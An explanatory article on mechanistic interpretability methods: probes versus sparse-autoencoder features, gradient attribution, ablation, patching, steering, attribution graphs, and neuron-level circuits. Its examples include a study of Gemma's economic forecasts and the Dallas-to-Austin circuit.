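For a map of one known concept, a supervised probe is usually more reliable than a sparse-autoencoder feature, provided there are enough good examples. The examples can include difficult cases, such as the repainted building and the rate rise that mentions no bank, so that training reduces these errors. Sparse-autoencoder training doesn't use the label "monetary policy", so it can't correct a feature for missing the concept.

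If every positive example used to train a probe mentions the Federal Reserve, the probe may learn to detect the name instead of the intended concept. A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Each probe needs labelled examples of its concept, so the researcher has to think of the concept first and then spend time collecting examples.

A sparse autoencoder offers thousands of candidate features without any labels, including ones that few researchers would have trained a probe for, such as the token "coff". It also divides a vector into several parts at once, so a reader can see what else is active at "Reserve" when the expected feature is inactive.

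A researcher could use the two methods together by drawing the map of a supervised monetary-policy probe directly below the SAE feature's map for the example sentence. If the probe is high at "inflation" and the feature is inactive there, absorption or splitting is a likely explanation, and the researcher could check the other features active on that token. If the feature is high and the probe is low, the feature may be firing wrongly, or the probe's training examples may have left out that way of talking about monetary policy.

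## Whether a feature matters where it fires

In the invented map, the interest-rate feature peaks at "rates", so it is tempting to conclude that the model uses the concept of interest rates there. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The feature represents the concept that its label describes.
2. Something later in the model uses the feature.
3. It uses the feature at the token where the activation is highest.
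4. A higher activation has a larger effect than a lower one.

Even if the label is perfect, the other three premises can fail. A model can represent something without using it. For example, a feature for capitalised words could fire strongly at "Reserve" but not affect any word the model predicts.

The premise about position is especially doubtful. The model may copy information from "rates" to a later token and then use only the copy, as with facts about a named entity. No attention comes after the last layer, so a peak at "rates" in that layer can't affect the model's prediction of the word after the full stop.

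Whether a feature matters also depends on the output in question. Suppose the example sentence continues with "Borrowing costs will", and we measure how strongly the model prefers "rise" to "fall":

$$m = \log \frac{P(\text{rise})}{P(\text{fall})}$$

If "rise" is three times as likely as "fall", *m* is about 1.1. By the prefix rule, the extra words don't change the map of the first ten tokens. They only add an output that each activation may or may not affect.

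### Input features and output features

Some features respond mainly to the text so far, and others mainly promote particular next words. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) calls the first kind input features and the second kind output features. Input features are common in early layers and output features in late ones. Many features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to label.

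An output feature for "rates" should peak at "interest", one token before the word it promotes, so someone labelling it from its peak would probably call it "interest". A researcher could test that label on "The doctors compared the twins' heart", which is also likely to continue with "rates". The feature should fire at "heart" if it is an output feature for "rates", but not if it is an input feature for "interest".

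The lists of promoted tokens on feature dashboards are another clue. Leaving out some rescaling, a feature with activation $a_t$ and direction $d$ directly changes the score of vocabulary token *v* by

$$\Delta \text{score}_v = a_t \, (d \cdot u_v)$$

where $u_v$ is the vector that the model uses to score that token. Ameisen and colleagues find these lists more meaningful for features in later layers. An early feature may act mostly through other features, which the formula leaves out. This may be why an archaic spelling ranks above "Monetary" for the Federal Reserve feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 9B.

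*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tests the division by swapping entities in prompts, such as Dallas for Oakland. It reports 64% transfer for the early features, which were at layer 6.3 on average, while features that promote a particular word averaged layer 16.4. The test covers only four families of prompts, so the exact layers may not generalise.

One feature can also have different roles in different texts. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature also fired in a list of academic citations. It was doing arithmetic there too, although the firing looks false because the text has no visible sum. The citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose volume numbers count from 1959, and the model was about to predict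 the year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### Activation times gradient

The cheapest way to estimate a feature's effect is to multiply its activation by a gradient. The gradient measures how much the output *m* would change per unit if the activation rose very slightly. One backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all features at all positions. These values are invented:

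| Feature and token | Activation | Gradient | Estimated contribution to *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve at "Reserve" | 8.0 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Interest rates at "rates" | 7.0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Monetary policy at "rates" | 6.0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Monetary policy at the full stop | 5.0 | 0.30 | 1.50 |

The interest-rate feature contributes 7.0 × 0.02 = 0.14, and the monetary-policy feature at the full stop contributes 5.0 × 0.30 = 1.50. The activation at the full stop is the lowest in the table but has the largest estimated effect. A contribution of 1.50 multiplies the odds of "rise" over "fall" by about 4.5, while one of 0.14 multiplies them by 1.15. The monetary-policy feature is more active at "rates" than at the full stop, but its estimated effect there is a fifth as large.

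These are first-order estimates, meaning they treat the output as a straight-line function of the activation. Suppose *m* rises by 0.5 per unit of activation until the interest-rate feature reaches 3.0, and by 0.02 per unit after that. At an activation of 7.0, the gradient is 0.02, so the estimate is 7.0 × 0.02 = 0.14. But removing the feature would lower *m* by 3.0 × 0.5 + 4.0 × 0.02 = 1.58. If the estimate for monetary policy at the full stop is accurate, the interest-rate feature is the more important of the two.

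Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between a baseline, such as zero, and the actual activation. In the example, the average gradient is about 0.226, and multiplying it by 7.0 gives the correct 1.58. Each point requires a backward pass. The method still changes one activation at a time, so it can miss cases where either of two features would be enough by itself.

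### Ablation and patching

Ablation removes a feature and measures what happens. To ablate a feature at position *t*, a researcher subtracts its contribution from the vector there and lets the model continue:

$$x_t' = x_t - a_t d$$

The rest of the vector stays as it was, including the part that the dictionary can't rebuild. Repeating this at each position tests where the feature matters. If removing the monetary-policy feature at the full stop lowers *m* from 2.0 to 0.7, but removing it at "inflation" leaves *m* at 2.0, the model is using the feature at the full stop for this output, even though its activation peaks at "inflation". The experiment that removed a sentiment direction only at commas used the same idea.

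A feature may still matter if ablating it doesn't change the output, because the same information could be available at another token or in another feature. Ablating both copies together can reveal this, but the researcher has to know which ones to remove.

Zero is a reasonable replacement value for a sparse feature, since the feature is usually zero. A neuron is rarely exactly zero, so setting it to zero could create a state that the model never encounters. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore mainly replaces activations with their average over a dataset.

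Patching replaces an activation with its value from another real sentence. A feature for rate increases might have an activation of 6.0 at "rates" in the example sentence, but 0.5 in a version with "cut" instead of "raised". A researcher can run the version with "cut", set this one activation to 6.0, and see whether the model now predicts that borrowing costs will rise. If it does, the feature at "rates" carries at least some of the difference between the sentences.

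The choice of pair determines what patching can detect. A monetary-policy feature might be equally active in both versions, so copying its activation would change nothing, even if the model needs the feature to answer at all. Patching at "Federal" or "Reserve" can't have any effect either, by the prefix rule.

Steering adds a chosen amount α of a feature's direction:

$$x_t' = x_t + \alpha d$$

It intervenes more strongly than the other tests, since α can be much larger than any activation the feature normally reaches. But it doesn't necessarily give the best evidence about what the model does without intervention.

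### A brain scan for economic forecasts

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2026) uses activation times gradient to estimate which economic concepts influence a model's forecasts. The November 2026 version studies Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model trained to follow instructions, with an open dictionary of 131,072 features for layer 20.

Most of these features have nothing to do with economics. Instead of labelling them all from their top examples, the researchers started with the concepts:

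1. They defined 46 topics, including Inflation, Monetary Policy and Quantitative Easing (large bond purchases by a central bank), and had a GPT model write short phrases about each in the style of a financial journalist.
2. They measured each feature's average activation on each topic's phrases.
3. They assigned each feature to the topic on which it was both strongly and selectively active.
4. They discarded features that were spread over too many topics, and within each topic kept the highest-scoring ones until these made up 80% of the total score.

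This left 7,278 features. To check the labels, the researchers steered with the top three features of each topic, one at a time, while asking for three economic concepts. Steering produced fitting vocabulary for nearly every topic, such as "option" and "call" for Derivatives. This is better evidence than activation alone because it tests how the features affect the output.

For the forecasts, the model read *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021. After each article, the prompt asked whether the news would increase or decrease one of 14 economic variables. The model had to answer with a single letter, P for an increase, N for a decrease or U for uncertain. For article *a*, the researchers measured its preference for an increase:

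$$\ell_a = \log \frac{p_a(P)}{p_a(N)}$$

They then computed the contribution of each feature *j* by multiplying its activation $z_{jas}$ at every token *s* by the gradient there, and adding up the results:

$$c_{ja} = \sum_{s} z_{jas} \, \frac{\partial \ell_a}{\partial z_{jas}}$$

Finally, they averaged the contributions over all articles in a month and combined the features of each topic, giving more weight to those that best fitted the topic. The table shows the leading group of topics for three of the forecasts. The shares are based on absolute values, so they measure the size of a contribution but not its direction.

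| Forecast | Leading group and its share | Largest topics within that group |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate on AAA bonds | Financial markets and instruments, 31% | Fixed income, 60% |
| Real consumption | Macroeconomics, 34% | GDP, 48%; quantitative easing, 24% |
| Real business investment, excluding housing | Corporate finance, 61% | Investments, 48%; capital spending, 21% |

The topics are sensible, but the AAA forecasts had almost no correlation with those of professional forecasters (0.09 for levels and −0.02 for revisions). The method describes how the model arrives at an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

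The experiment also shows why activation and influence need separate measurements. The prompt gives the article before it names the variable, so every activation on the article's tokens must be the same for all 14 forecasts, by the prefix rule. A map of those activations therefore can't distinguish a consumption forecast from a bond forecast. The gradients can differ because they measure effects on an answer that comes after the question.

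Chen and colleagues also compare activations without gradients. For an article about the bank BNY Mellon, features for passive investing were unusually active when the question was about the S&P 500 stock index, and features for human resources were unusually active when it was about employment. These differences can arise only at the variable's name or later, so they can't be differences in how the model read the article. The name alone doesn't explain them either, because the researchers subtract each question's usual activation. The researchers acknowledge that activation alone doesn't identify a feature's effect on the answer.

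Summing over tokens loses where the effect occurs. A feature that contributes +0.8 at the headline and −0.8 in the last paragraph gets a total of zero. Keeping the products for each token separate would give an influence map, which could appear directly below the activation map. The products would still be first-order estimates, so the largest would be worth checking by ablation.

### The Treasury-bill forecast

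The model did badly on one of the 14 forecasts, the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills, where its predictions had a correlation of −0.40 with the professionals'. They disagreed mostly during the 2008 financial crisis, when the model predicted a rise and the professionals predicted a decline.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues gave the model a one-sentence news item about a crisis caused by the housing bubble and asked for a forecast with a short explanation. The model predicted that the rate would rise because nervous investors would buy Treasury bills. This reasoning is wrong because more demand raises the price of the bills, which lowers their interest rate. The answer also didn't mention the central bank.

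The researchers then strengthened the feature most closely associated with quantitative easing, using α = 100. The model predicted a decline, with the explanation that central banks such as the Federal Reserve typically lower interest rates to stimulate the economy. When they applied the same steering to the newspaper articles, the false rise in 2008 became a decline that closely followed the professionals' revisions.

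This is good evidence that the direction can change the forecast, because the prompt and the model's weights stayed the same, but much weaker evidence that the original error came from too little activation of this feature. The direction might push the model towards "decrease" whatever the news says. A useful control would be news of an overheating economy, for which a rise is the right forecast. If the steered model predicted a decline there too, steering would have replaced one error with another. Steering with a random direction of the same length would be another useful control.

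Steering clearly brought the central bank into the model's stated reason, but the model may not have computed its forecast from that reason. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues asked the model which topics mattered for its forecasts and compared its answers with the gradient-based contributions. The two agreed only partly, and for the Treasury-bill rate the correlation was not statistically significant.

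The experiment also does not show where the model uses the feature, because the researchers added the direction at every token of the prompt. The effect could have come from "crisis", from "treasury bill" or from the last token before the answer.

### Making steering a better test

Steering is more informative if the effect grows gradually with α than if it is a single change at one strength. In the study of coffee and coffins, for example, steering a tennis feature first produced soccer, and produced tennis only at a higher strength. Chen and colleagues steered a feature for positive sentiment while the model classified company news as positive or negative. The share of positive classifications rose steadily with α, from 58.4% at α = −100 to 67.6% without steering and 77.4% at α = 100.

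Including a question whose answer should stay the same also helps. In one test, the model chose between two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. A more cautious investor should still choose the $12 million project. Steering with a feature for caution never changed the model's correct answer, but prompting the model to be more risk-averse eventually did. The feature's effect was therefore more specific than the instruction's, at least on this question.

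The strength still matters. As in the experiments with known and unknown entities, a very strong intervention doesn't show what an ordinary activation does.

To test whether a feature's location matters, a researcher can steer it at one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues did this while Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

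The researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green", trying each position in turn. Only steering at the line break changed the probability of the final word. In a sample of 25 other poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the next line end with that word in 70% of cases, and the model often changed the rest of the line to fit.

This is strong evidence that the model plans some rhymes at the line break. A reader of the map might have dismissed activation on a blank token as noise. The team found planning features in only about half the poems it examined, which could mean that the model doesn't always plan or that the dictionary lacks features for some words.

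### Attribution graphs

The tests so far measure a feature's effect on the output without showing the steps in between. An attribution graph estimates those steps for one prompt. Each node is a feature at a particular token, and each link shows how much one feature contributes to a later one or to the output.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector but doesn't show how the model computes the next one. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer, and together they learn to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the researchers build the graph as follows:

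1. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features.
2. They fix the attention weights at the values from the original model.
3. They add error nodes for everything the transcoder fails to reproduce, so that the final output matches exactly.
4. They compute the links and remove the nodes and links with little influence on the output.

With attention fixed, features affect one another in proportion to their activations. The link from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

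$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The strength of a link between two features is again activation times gradient, with the second feature as the target. A feature's value before its threshold is applied is the sum of its incoming links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting "Austin" receives 2.4 from features for Texas, 1.8 from features that promote capitals and 0.3 directly from features for Dallas. If the threshold is 3.0, the feature fires, because the sum is 4.5. It would not fire without the Texas features, which would reduce the sum to 2.1, or without the capital features, which would reduce it to 2.7.

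The example comes from a real graph that Lindsey and colleagues made for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". The graph has these main steps:

1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, although the prompt doesn't contain that word.
2. Features for "capital" activate output features that promote the name of a capital.
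3. The Texas features and the capital-promoting features together activate features that promote "Austin".

A weaker shortcut also leads from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas.

A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested each step in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-promoting features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-promoting features made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

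The team then made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas. On the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This combines patching with steering, and it is the best evidence for the intermediate step. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features should not have produced California's capital.

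Graphs also support the distinction between activation and influence more generally. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared several ways of predicting how ablating a feature would change the output. The feature's influence in the graph, counting all paths to the output, predicted this much better than the size of its activation did.

The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases are successes that capture only a small part of the mechanism. In the 18-layer model, the largest transcoder matched the original model's next-token prediction on only 50% of test prompts before the researchers added error nodes, which make the outputs match but can't be interpreted. Researchers also group and label the features by hand, so another team might simplify the same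 graph differently.

Because attention is held fixed, the graph shows what information moves between tokens but not why attention moved it. When the 18-layer model was given an opening N and completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had minimal influence in the graph. The researchers think the word mainly affected where attention went. The unknown-entity feature described earlier works partly by making attention draw less on a name, so this kind of graph would probably understate the feature's importance.

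Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced software for making these graphs on open models, with an interactive display on Neuronpedia. A reader could use it on the example sentence, for instance to trace which features at which tokens lead a model from "raised interest" to "rates".

### The same circuit in neurons

Arora and colleagues question whether tracing a circuit requires learned features. Earlier work often compared sparse autoencoders with an MLP's output vector. They used the neurons inside the MLP instead, and the resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller.

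Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". They scored each neuron by the difference in its activation between the two sentences, multiplied by a gradient. The same neuron at two positions counted as two separate units. They then kept only the highest-scoring units and set all others to their average values. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains:

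$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{none}}$ is the preference when every unit is set to its average value. If the full model's preference is 4.0, the circuit's is 3.8 and $m_{\text{none}}$ is 0, faithfulness is 0.95. The team also ran the reverse test, removing the circuit and keeping everything else. This should destroy the preference.

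With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. The gap closed when the team switched to RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations while computing the gradient. RelP needs one backward pass, while the team's integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. The approximation affects only the choice of neurons, since the researchers ran the final tests on the original model.

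They also repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Automatic tracing found 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, promoting a capital and promoting "Austin". Steering the "state" group didn't change the model's top answer, but steering the other five changed it as expected.

One neuron in layer 23 was described by where it fires, on the word "is" in statements about state capitals, but its main role seems to be to promote the capital's name. For most of 50 similar questions, changing this neuron's activation was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

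| | Lindsey and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Units | Features of a cross-layer transcoder, 30 million in total | The model's own MLP neurons |
| Additional training | A transcoder for the whole model | None |
| Reconstruction error | Yes, in error nodes | None |
| Test of the Texas step | Replacing Texas with California gives "Sacramento" | Suppressing the Texas neurons gives other state capitals |

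The two teams used different models and different units, so their agreement makes it less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of one dictionary. Arora and colleagues' result isn't fully independent, though, because they knew which groups to look for and selected the neurons by hand. They also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

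Their results don't show that neurons have only one meaning. A sparse feature may still give the clearer map for seeing what a highlighted word has in common with others. But neurons now seem to be a serious alternative for finding which parts of the model produced a particular answer, and using them avoids the question of whether the dictionary has left something out.
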